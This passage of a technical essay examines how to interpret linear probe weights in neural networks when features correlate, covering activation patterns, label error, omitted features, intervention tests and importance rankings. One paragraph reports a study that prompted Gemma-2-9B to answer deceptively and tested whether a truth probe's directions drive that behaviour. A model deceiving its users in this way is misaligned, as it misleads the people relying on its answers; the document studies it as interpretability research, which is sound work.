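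Whether a suppressor is important depends on what "important" means. The probe predicts worse without it, so it matters for prediction. Wilming and colleagues instead require an important feature to have some statistical association with the target, and a suppressor has none. A researcher who wants to know where a network stores a feature needs something like the second definition. Weights are very weak evidence for that purpose. Haufe and colleagues point out that nonzero weights on both channels show only that at least one contains the signal.

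### From weights to activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues distinguish a probe's weights, which describe how to combine the coordinates to extract a feature, from its *activation pattern*, which describes how each coordinate varies with the extracted feature. To get the pattern, regress the activations on the probe's output $\hat{s} = w^\top x$:

$$x = a\,\hat{s} + \varepsilon$$

All variables have mean zero, and the errors are uncorrelated with $\hat{s}$. Multiplying both sides by $\hat{s}$ and averaging gives

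$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, \hat{s})}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})} = \frac{\Sigma w}{w^\top \Sigma w}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The conversion thus amounts to multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix and rescaling. For several probes with weight matrix $W$, the patterns are the columns of $\Sigma W \Sigma_{\hat{s}}^{-1}$, where $\Sigma_{\hat{s}}$ is the covariance matrix of the probes' outputs.

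In the two-channel example, if the signal has variance 1 and the disturbance has variance $v$,

$$\Sigma w = \begin{bmatrix}1+v & v\\ v & v\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1\\ -1\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}1\\ 0\end{bmatrix}$$

The pattern assigns the signal to the first channel only, however strong the disturbance is.

Haufe and colleagues checked the conversion from weights to patterns on scalp electrode recordings, where physics limits what a real pattern can look like. They extracted five rhythms from a resting brain and compared each rhythm's pattern and weights with the electric field of the best-fitting single source inside the head. The patterns correlated with these fields at 0.96 to 0.98, and the weights at only 0.27 to 0.56.

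In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) applied the same distinction to concept vectors in image networks. They added artificial concepts to pictures, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and recorded how the activations changed. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and on all three datasets, the patterns were closer to this change than the classifier weights, while the weights separated the pictures better. The test suits patterns because a pattern estimates nearly the same thing as the average change from adding a concept. It is still the right test for finding out how a concept shifts the activations.

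For a least-squares probe, $w = \Sigma^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(x, y)$, so the pattern $\Sigma w$ is $\mathrm{Cov}(x, y)$, the covariance of each coordinate with the label. A researcher could compute it without fitting a probe. For a yes-or-no label, it is proportional to the difference of class means, as Pahde and colleagues also show. For penalized or logistic probes, the equivalence is only approximate.

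A pattern therefore separates correlated features no better than a mean difference does, as Haufe and colleagues acknowledge. They add that an inaccurate probe gives an inaccurate pattern, because noise left in the probe's output makes noisy channels look relevant. A probe with few nonzero weights doesn't necessarily have a simple pattern either. If a lasso probe keeps only one coordinate, its pattern still includes every coordinate correlated with that one.

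Brain researchers who use the conversion still interpret the signs of the resulting patterns cautiously. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses only the absolute values, because class labels, regularization and correlations between brain sources can all affect the sign.

A zero in the pattern doesn't show that the network ignores that coordinate. If later layers also compute $x_1 - x_2$ to recover the signal, the network relies on $x_2$ just as the probe does, so changing $x_2$ would change the network's output even though $x_2$ doesn't carry the signal.

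### Errors in the labels

Labels can also contain random errors. In a decoding probe, these errors only make the weights noisier, which more data can fix. In an encoding probe, where the labels are the predictors, they bias the weights at any sample size.

Suppose a coordinate depends only on formality, with a weight of 0.5. Politeness has no effect, but it correlates with formality at 0.9. The politeness labels are exact, while the formality labels contain random error with a variance of 0.2. The true formality scores have a variance of 1, so two independent raters with this much error would agree at a correlation of 0.83. With unlimited data, least squares gives

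$$\begin{bmatrix}w_{\text{form}}\\ w_{\text{pol}}\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}1.2 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{bmatrix}^{-1}\begin{bmatrix}0.50\\ 0.45\end{bmatrix} \approx \begin{bmatrix}0.24\\ 0.23\end{bmatrix}$$

Formality's weight falls by half, and politeness's weight is almost as large. Standardizing the formality labels raises their weight only to 0.27. The probe uses politeness because politeness helps correct the errors in the formality labels.

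In general, if the true weight is $\beta$ and the label error has variance $e$, the two weights are

$$w_{\text{form}} = \beta\,\frac{1-r^2}{1-r^2+e}, \qquad w_{\text{pol}} = \beta\,\frac{r\,e}{1-r^2+e}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$ and $e = 0.2$, this gives:

| Correlation $r$ | Weight of formality (true value 0.50) | Weight of politeness (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
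| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The damage from measurement error depends on the error variance relative to $1-r^2$, the share of formality's variance that politeness can't predict. An error variance of 0.2 is small next to the total variance of 1, but at $r = 0.9$ it is slightly larger than the 0.19 that least squares uses to estimate formality's weight. For this reason, *Classical Measurement Error* (2019), an econometrics blog post, warns against dismissing an error just because it seems small.

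Standard errors don't reflect this bias. If the unexplained part of the coordinate has a variance of 1, the false politeness weight is about 13 standard errors from zero with 10,000 independent texts, and more texts make it look even more certain. *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions* found the same problem in medical simulations. Errors in one variable shifted the estimated effect of another, correlated variable that was measured exactly, while the spread of the estimates stayed at about 0.07 or 0.08.

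Averaging labels from four independent raters would cut the error variance to 0.05 and bring the weights to 0.40 and 0.09. A researcher who knows the error variance, for example from repeated ratings, can also subtract it from the variance of the formality labels before solving for the weights. Neither method corrects errors that the raters share, such as mistaking politeness for formality.

### Omitted features

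An encoding probe holds constant only the features it includes. As in the earlier example of text length, part of an omitted feature's effect passes to the included ones. With unlimited data, their weights converge to

$$w_{\text{included}} + w_{\text{omitted}}\,\gamma$$

where $\gamma$ contains the weights from a regression of the omitted feature on the included ones.

For example, suppose a coordinate responds only to hedging (phrases like "perhaps" or "I think"), with a weight of 0.5, and no one has labelled hedging. Hedging correlates at 0.6 with politeness and at 0.5 with formality, and those two features correlate with each other at 0.9. Regressing hedging on them gives coefficients of 0.79 for politeness and −0.21 for formality. The encoding probe's weights are half of these, 0.39 and −0.11, although neither feature affects the coordinate. Formality's weight is negative even though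 its marginal correlation with the coordinate is positive.

The probe's residuals can't reveal the problem directly, because least squares makes them uncorrelated with every included predictor. Adding hedging as a predictor would solve it, but someone would have to think of it and be able to label it accurately.

This limits what an encoding probe can establish by controlling for correlated features. Shen and colleagues found that grammatical features improved the reconstruction of activations even when word-level features were in the regression. They concluded that the models encode syntactic information beyond what lexical features can explain. That is plausible, but the word vectors may imperfectly measure what the models represent about each word. The grammatical labels, which also depend on the word, could then pick up part of what the word vectors miss, as politeness did for formality.

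### Prediction and use

Even with perfect labels and no omitted features, a probe describes only a statistical relation between activations and a feature. The network may compute its output from directions other than the probe's.

Emneby and colleagues fitted probes to a small transformer using every possible sequence of one to eight symbols, weighted by probability, so the fit had no sampling error. Steering with the least-squares probe still failed, with an error about 110 times that of the best ridge probe. A single direction accounted for 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight, so a ranking by raw weight would put it first. But that direction was nearly constant, with a variance of about $10^{-18}$, which may be little more than rounding error in the stored activations.

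In Llama-2-7B, they tested each probe for birth years by taking one person's activation along the probe's direction and inserting it into the activation for another person. If the model uses that direction, its predicted decade of birth should move towards the first person's decade. The table gives the mean squared error, in squared decades:

| Direction | Error after the exchange |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 13.7 |
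| Least-squares probe | 13.7 |
| Ridge probe | 7.1 |
| Direction trained on the exchange itself | 6.4 |

Sampling error affects this least-squares probe but not the transformer's. The ridge probe also succeeded partly because Emneby and colleagues chose its penalty by the outcome of the exchanges. Even so, fitting a ridge probe for prediction alone would not have identified the penalty that worked best for steering.

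Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a ranking by weights more directly in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They took a published truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and asked the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They then ranked 16,384 sparse-autoencoder entries by how closely each entry's direction aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to the entry. Only 12 entries were in the top 100 of both rankings.

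Removing 16 entries that were high in both the probe's ranking and a ranking of influence on the model's answer changed that answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing equally large sets that were high only in the probe's ranking changed about 6% of answers, and removing random sets changed 1%. This comparison exaggerates the difference between the first two groups, because the first was chosen for ranking high in influence and the second for ranking low. When Tiwari and colleagues made the rankings on half the statements and tested them on the rest, the figures for those groups were closer, at 12% and 8.5%.

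A fairer test is to choose entries based on the probe alone. Removing the 16 entries best aligned with its weights changed 6.1% of answers. Removing 16 chosen for their contribution to the probe's output, which also depends on how active they are, changed 17.6%. Part of the failure is therefore a problem of scale, since an entry with a large weight contributes little if it is rarely active. The changes also didn't make the model more truthful. In a sample of 800 statements, removing 16 shared entries changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only four from "false" to "true".

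The mismatch can also go in the other direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks trained to count objects. It found that in the middle layers, the activations for the objects influenced the answer even though a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could read the count well from these activations, but they no longer affected the answer.

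An intervention that has no effect is hard to interpret when coordinates are redundant. Suppose a network stores the same value $y$ in two coordinates but uses only the second, while a probe reads only the first. Deleting the first disables the probe and leaves the network's answer unchanged, even though the network uses $y$. Jiang (2026) uses this example in *Refit the Probe* to explain a result from real networks. After removing a probe's direction from the activations, Jiang fitted a new probe, which was nearly always as accurate as the first.

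Jiang first removed a single direction from two pretrained language models fine-tuned to track whether a string of bits contained an odd or even number of ones, and neither model showed a clear loss of accuracy. Jiang then removed one direction after another, refitting the probe each time. Removing 256 of their 768 directions this way reduced the models' accuracy above chance by 71% and 89%, while removing 256 random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Most of these removals were incomplete, because a new probe could still do better than chance.

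So the inert least-squares probe for birth years shows that Llama-2-7B doesn't rely on that direction. It doesn't show that the model ignores birth years, and the ridge probe's success suggests that the model uses them. Complete removal isn't conclusive either. In one of Jiang's smaller networks, removing 23 directions left a new linear probe at chance level, but the network still solved the task. It may have used the information in a form that no linear probe can detect.

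## Measuring importance when features are correlated

With 200 texts, a researcher can estimate fairly precisely how much politeness and formality matter together, but not how much each matters on its own. The researcher can report the joint and separate contributions as different quantities, or collect texts in which the two features vary separately. Both approaches describe statistical relations, so showing that a network uses a feature still requires an intervention.

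### Unique and shared contributions

The *unique contribution* of a feature is the loss in explained variance when a researcher removes the feature and refits the probe. Setting the politeness weight to zero while leaving the formality weight at 0.20 would raise the expected squared error by 0.09. Refitting the probe raises the formality weight to 0.47 and limits the increase in error to 0.017, because formality predicts most of what politeness predicted.

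For a least-squares probe and a standardized predictor,

$$U_j = R^2 - R^2_{-j} = \frac{w_j^2}{\mathrm{VIF}_j \times \mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

where $R^2_{-j}$ is the share of variance that the probe explains without feature $j$. A feature with a high VIF can therefore have a large weight and a tiny unique contribution.

*Commonality analysis* splits the explained variance into the part unique to each feature and the part shared by each combination of features. With two features, this takes three fits. In the running example, politeness alone explains 18.6% of the target's variance, formality alone explains 17.8%, and the two together explain 19.2%. Politeness therefore uniquely contributes 1.4 percentage points (19.2 − 17.8), and formality 0.6 (19.2 − 18.6). The remaining 17.2 points are shared, so a probe could get them from either feature.

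The next table adds the samples of the two researchers who disagreed about the weights. It assumes that the features correlate at exactly 0.9 in both samples and that the error variance is 1.

| Share of the target's variance | True weights | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features together | 19.2% | 19.7% | 19.5% |
| Unique to politeness | 1.4% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Unique to formality | 0.6% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
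| Shared | 17.2% | 16.6% | 16.9% |

The two researchers drew opposite conclusions from their weights, but their commonality analyses are nearly the same. Both researchers would report that the features explain just under 20% of the variance and that most of this is shared between the features.

Unique contributions don't help rank the two features, though. In a model with only two predictors, both have the same VIF, so the one with the larger absolute weight also has the larger unique contribution. With 200 texts, the chance of ranking them in the wrong order is still 38%.

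With more than two features, the rankings by weight and by unique contribution can differ. Suppose the probe also includes humour, which is uncorrelated with the other two features and has a true weight of 0.22. Its unique contribution is 3.8%, compared with 1.3% for politeness, although politeness has the larger weight. A feature with a near-duplicate in the probe usually has a small unique contribution, even if it is strongly related to the target.

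*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) combines three scores to predict which kinds of misbehaviour a language model will learn from its fine-tuning data. One score measures how coherently the data target a particular failure, and another is the highest such score over all failures. These two correlate at 0.97, and the first gets a negative weight. The paper calls this a collinearity artifact, not evidence that targeting a failure makes it less likely, and refits the predictor without each score in turn to check that no conclusion depends on the sign. Only the third score proved indispensable. Because each of the two correlated scores can replace the other, removing them one at a time can't show that they are jointly unimportant. A researcher would have to remove both at once to test that.

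Estimated unique contributions are also noisy. In a sample of 200 texts, adding a feature unrelated to the target raises the explained variance by about 0.4 percentage points on average, not much less than the true unique contribution of formality. Using held-out texts removes this upward bias, but the estimate then also reflects the lower estimation error of a probe with fewer weights. With fewer than about 130 training texts, removing formality would improve the predictions on average, even though its true weight is 0.20.

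The shared part can be negative, which is a sign of suppression. In the earlier example of two brain-recording channels, the first channel alone explains 10% of the signal's variance, the second explains none, and together they explain all of it. The unique contributions are therefore 100% and 90%, and the shared part is −90%.

The main drawback of commonality analysis is the number of parts, which is $2^p - 1$ for $p$ features. Three features give seven parts, and ten give 1,023. Researchers with many features usually group them into a few blocks and analyse the blocks instead.

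### Dividing the shared part

Some measures divide the shared variance among the features so that each feature gets a single figure. *Interpreting Multiple Linear Regression* (Nathans, Oswald and Nimon, 2012) describes several. The *product measure* multiplies each feature's standardized weight by its correlation with the target. The *relative weights* method replaces the features with uncorrelated components that resemble them as closely as possible, then traces the explained variance back to the original features. With two features, the relative weights method gives each one its unique part plus half of the shared part. Under both measures, the features' figures add up to the total explained variance. Each cell below gives the figure for politeness, then the figure for formality.

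| Measure | True weights | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product measure | 11.6%, 7.6% | 17.9%, 1.8% | 3.7%, 15.8% |
| Relative weights | 10.0%, 9.2% | 11.4%, 8.3% | 8.6%, 10.9% |

The product measure is as unstable as the weights it uses. Relative weights are much steadier, mainly because they split the large shared part equally, which is a convention rather than a finding. The researchers still rank the two features differently. Nathans and colleagues argue that "variable importance" has no meaning apart from a specific measure, and advise naming the measure used.

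Shapley values extend the equal split to any number of features by averaging what each feature adds over all the orders in which the features could enter the model. Their uncertainty is hard to estimate when features are collinear. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) simulated two features with a correlation of 0.9 and repeated the analysis 50 times at each sample size. As the sample grew from 500 to 2,000 rows, the reported standard error fell from 0.29 to 0.15, but the actual spread of the estimates only fell from 0.51 to 0.46. The estimates were right on average, but the reported standard errors made each one look more precise than it was.

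### Conditional probing

For a decoding probe, the corresponding question is whether the activations help predict politeness once formality is known. The usual way to account for a known variable is to compare a probe on the activations with a separate probe on a baseline, such as the word itself. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt et al., 2021) shows how this comparison can fail. Suppose a network's activations encode a word's part of speech only where the word leaves it ambiguous. Few words are ambiguous, so the activations would predict part of speech worse than the word does, and the comparison would miss the information the activations add.

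Their alternative is to give the baseline to both probes:

$$\text{conditional score} = \mathrm{Perf}([B;\, h]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;\, 0])$$

Here $B$ is the baseline, $h$ is the activation, and Perf is the probe's performance on held-out data. The second probe gets a vector of zeros in place of the activation, so the measure includes only what the activations add to the baseline.

The two-feature model from earlier, with $r = 0.9$ and $s^2 = 1$, shows how far the methods can differ. Formality labels alone explain 81% of the variance in politeness, and the activations alone explain 63%. Subtracting the label score from the activation score gives −18 points. A probe given both explains 84%, which is 3 points more than the labels alone, and this gain is the conditional score. The probe puts no weight on the network's formality direction because the exact formality labels make it redundant, so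 conditioning removes the mixing of the two features from the activation weights.

Hewitt and colleagues used the method to ask where language models keep grammatical information. ELMo has two layers above its word vectors. In the usual comparison, the first layer gave 0.20 bits more information about part of speech than the word vectors did, and the second gave 0.16. The conditional scores were 0.22 and 0.20, a decline half as large. In RoBERTa, which has twelve layers, part-of-speech information also seemed to fade in the later layers, but the information that the word vectors lacked persisted much deeper. Conditioning did not change the trends for sentiment or for named entities, such as people and places.

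These scores depend on the kind of probe. A linear probe may not extract all the information in the baseline, and the activations then score higher if they contain the same information in a more accessible form. Hewitt and colleagues accept this because they want to measure usable information.

Errors in the baseline are a bigger problem. Suppose the network represents formality but nothing else about politeness, and the formality labels contain random error with a variance of 0.2. The activations then improve the prediction of politeness by 1.9 points, only because they improve the estimate of formality. That is nearly two thirds of the score in the previous example, where the network did represent politeness separately.

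### Comparing blocks of features in an encoding probe

Shen and colleagues applied the removal method to whole blocks of features. They studied BERT and three versions of the speech model wav2vec2: the original, one fine-tuned to transcribe speech and one fine-tuned to identify speakers. The data came from 100 hours of recorded audiobooks, with about 230,000 rows for the speech models and 180,000 for the text model. The speech probes predicted the activations from five blocks:

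| Block | Contents |
|---|---|
| Acoustics | 25 measurements of the sound, such as pitch and loudness |
| Phonetics | The probability of each speech sound at that moment |
| Speaker | One yes-or-no column per speaker |
| Syntax | Part of speech, grammatical role, depth in the sentence's tree, position in the sentence, sentence length |
| Lexicon | A 100-number fastText vector, which is the same wherever the word occurs |

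They fitted a ridge regression at each layer, removed one or two blocks, and refitted. For each fit, they chose the penalty by cross-validation from values between 0.001 and 100,000. They measured a block's contribution as the resulting increase in unexplained variance on held-out data.

In the original and transcription models, acoustics and phonetics each contributed more than the speaker's identity at every layer. In the last four layers of the speaker-identification model, by contrast, the full probe explained most of the variance, but without the speaker block it explained almost none. A decoding probe could still recover speech sounds from these layers with some accuracy, although the phonetic block contributed almost nothing to predicting the activations.

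Removing the lexicon block hurt the regression more than removing the syntax block did in BERT and in the original and transcription versions of wav2vec2. But removing syntax always hurt somewhat, even with the word vectors still in the regression. Both blocks contributed more in BERT than in the speech models. Results for other text and speech models were broadly similar.

These effects are unlikely to be due to the particular frames sampled or to having fewer predictors. Across ten more random selections of frames, the 95% intervals for the average differences were less than 0.002 wide. Shuffling a block's values, which keeps the number of predictors the same, gave nearly the same results as removing the block. The new selections came from the same audiobooks, so they don't measure how much the results would vary with other speakers or texts.

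The syntax block's effect is less clearly due to grammar. The block includes word position and sentence length, which fastText vectors hardly predict ($R^2$ of about 0.01). BERT receives each token's position as part of its input, so position alone could account for some of the block's contribution. The block may also make up for gaps in the word vectors, from which a linear classifier recovered part of speech only 62.8% of the time. Removing the part-of-speech and grammatical-role columns separately, with exact word identity in the regression, would be a stricter test.

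Comparisons between blocks also depend on their size. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors in the original wav2vec2 from 100 dimensions to 25, the same number as the acoustic block, the lexicon kept only about 57% of its contribution, and with ten dimensions it kept about 29%. They therefore trust comparisons of the same block across models more than rankings of different blocks within one model. They also stress that the method is observational and can't establish a feature's role in the network's computation.

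### The theorem on rankings

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, approach the problem from the ranking itself. They proved that no ranking of correlated features can have all three of the following properties when different models order the features differently:

- *Faithful*: the ranking agrees with the importance scores in each model.
- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for every model.
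- *Complete*: the ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other.

The proof is short. Suppose politeness has the higher score in one model and formality has the higher score in another. A complete ranking must put one of them first, and a stable ranking must use that order for both models. That order contradicts one model's scores, so the ranking isn't faithful. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics.

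The conclusion depends mainly on the assumption that both models exist, which they call the Rashomon property. They argue that random training makes this property inevitable for any correlated features. That argument also needs the features to be interchangeable in their relation to the target, which correlation alone doesn't guarantee. In their own test on 32,581 loans, the borrower's age and the length of the credit history correlated at 0.86, yet their order of importance was stable because age was about three times as important.

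A least-squares probe has only one solution for a given dataset when there are more examples than predictors and no exact collinearity. Refitting it with another random seed gives the same weights, and ranking features by absolute weight is faithful, stable and, barring exact ties, complete. The same is true of a ridge or ridge-penalized logistic probe once the fitting algorithm has converged. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this exception for procedures that always produce a single model.

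The theorem becomes relevant again if "every model" includes probes fitted to new datasets. For linear regression, Caraker and colleagues give the same variance for the difference between two weights as the one behind the earlier sample-size formula. Both orders remain possible at any finite sample size, so a complete ranking still can't agree with every possible sample, but the conflict becomes rare as the sample grows. In the running example, the fitted weights are in the wrong order in 38% of samples of 200 texts and 2% of samples of 8,000. The chance of either order stays at 50% only if the true weights are equal, and then there is no correct order. Caraker and colleagues write that such a ranking remains a coin flip even with infinite data, but with unlimited data least squares would give the two features equal weights.

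Another version of the theorem covers all models whose loss is within some tolerance of the minimum, which includes many more probes. Changing the weights from 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.25 each raises the expected squared error by only 0.05%, so any larger tolerance admits probes in which either weight is the larger. Whether the theorem applies then depends on the tolerance. With fewer examples than coordinates, no tolerance is needed, because infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data equally well.

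Their survey of 77 public datasets doesn't settle how often linear probes have this problem. For each dataset, they trained 20 gradient-boosted models, which add up many small decision trees. They ranked the features by SHAP scores, which use Shapley values to divide a prediction among its inputs. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 was ranked in its less common order in more than 10% of the models. Datasets with many features had many more chances to include such a pair. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

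The models differed because each tree used a random part of the data. When Caraker and colleagues turned off this sampling in a separate test, all 50 models gave identical rankings. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) attributes much of the instability to boosting's sequential fitting. Each tree fits the error left by earlier trees, so importance concentrates on whichever correlated feature happened to be used first. Least squares fits all its weights together and doesn't have this effect.

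Other evidence suggests that the rate for trees doesn't carry over. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) retrained several kinds of model and compared each kind's rankings of 47 features across runs. The linear model's rankings correlated at 0.917 on average, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for tree ensembles. But the tree ensembles were the most stable for the five most important features. Much of the disagreement over the full list came from features of little importance.

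### Reporting ties

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, averages importance scores across independently trained models, usually at least 25, and reports a tie when the average difference between two features' scores isn't statistically significant. In simulations with groups of correlated features, averaging scores from 25 models reduced the rate of reversals from 16–19% to 3–4%.

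Real data can require averaging many more models. For two measurements of tumour size that correlate at 0.98, averaging 25 models still gave reversals 30% of the time. The reported rate fell to zero with 50 models, but the pool contained only 50, so every average probably used the same ones. The paper's formula implies that the rate would be about 14% with 50 models and that reaching 5% would take about 120.

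For a least-squares probe, averaging over random seeds has no effect because every fit is the same. Averaging over bootstrap samples doesn't solve the problem either, since the average stays close to the original fit, including its sampling error. The DASH significance test would be seriously misleading here because it divides the standard deviation of the differences by the square root of the number of models. If the first researcher ran it on 25 bootstrap refits, the difference of 0.40 would be about 6.3 standard errors from zero, and more refits would make the difference look even more certain.

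Reporting ties still works if the test uses the standard error of the difference between the weights, which is 0.32 with 200 texts. The first researcher's 95% interval for politeness minus formality runs from −0.22 to 1.02, and the second's from −0.92 to 0.32. Both researchers would report a tie, and both intervals contain the true difference of 0.10. Publishing the interval is better than publishing only the tie, because a tie can mean either that the weights are nearly equal or that the sample is too small to tell.

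### Grouping correlated features

A researcher who doesn't need to separate politeness from formality can treat them as one group. With 200 texts, the sum of their weights has a standard error of 0.07, less than half the standard error of either weight alone. Replacing both scores with their average reduces the explained variance only from 19.22% to 19.18%. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting a group's total importance and stating that the order of the features within it is unstable.

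Summing weights makes sense only for standardized features that measure similar things in the same direction. For a mixed group, a safer measure is the drop in performance after removing the whole group and refitting. This also works for decoding probes, where the unique contribution of one coordinate among thousands is usually close to zero. Larger groups tend to have larger contributions, as the lexicon block did, so comparisons between groups should account for size.

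Caraker and colleagues group features whose pairwise correlation exceeds 0.5, but this would miss the overall style rating in the earlier example, which had a VIF of 50 even though its highest pairwise correlation was 0.31. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues would identify it. Principal components avoid the choice of groups by replacing the features with uncorrelated combinations, but these often have no clear meaning.

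Another way to find substitutes is to examine many good models. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) collects sparse models that fit almost as well as the best one and counts how often each feature appears. In a simulation where feature 600 was one of the true predictors, feature 599 appeared in its place, but the two had similar importance scores. The best model alone would not have shown that they were nearly interchangeable.

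### Data in which the features vary separately

Grouping does not show which feature matters more. A researcher can find this out with fewer texts by choosing or writing ones in which the features are less correlated. By the earlier sample-size formula, separating the weights takes 8,000 independent rows at a correlation of 0.9, 1,600 at 0.5, and 800 at zero.

The reason is easiest to see with yes-or-no labels. Suppose half of the texts are polite and half are formal:

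| Correlation | Texts with only one of the two features | Rows needed | Such texts among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5% | 8,000 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1,600 | 400 |
| 0 | 50% | 800 | 400 |

Every design needs the same 400 texts that are polite but informal, or formal but impolite. The other texts help to estimate the total effect of the two features, but not the difference between their effects. Discarding texts from an existing dataset until the correlation falls therefore doesn't make the estimate of the difference more precise. Finding or writing more of the unusual texts does help, and it saves labelling and computation.

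Researchers often get these texts by rewriting each original in all four combinations of politeness and formality. The four versions are not independent, so researchers should treat them as one group when splitting the data and computing standard errors. Rewriting may also change other properties, such as length, and create new correlations in place of the old one.

Removing the natural correlation also changes the features' measured importance. With the same weights, the two features explain 19.2% of the target's variance at a correlation of 0.9 but only 11.5% at zero. The unique contribution of politeness rises from 1.4% to 8.0%, and the shared contribution disappears. Balanced data give better estimates of the weights, but the features' importance in ordinary text has to be measured on ordinary text.

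The weights fitted on the balanced dataset may also not apply to natural texts. A polite but informal message may express politeness through different words than a polite business letter does, and a network may represent the two differently. If so, the weights are precise averages over combinations that rarely occur. A researcher can check by adding an interaction term, the product of the two features, or by testing the fitted weights on natural texts.

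As the two-feature model showed, a decoding probe for politeness is more accurate on natural texts if it also uses formality, so balancing the training data makes it less accurate on those texts. But if the aim is to find the direction that represents politeness, the probe shouldn't use formality.
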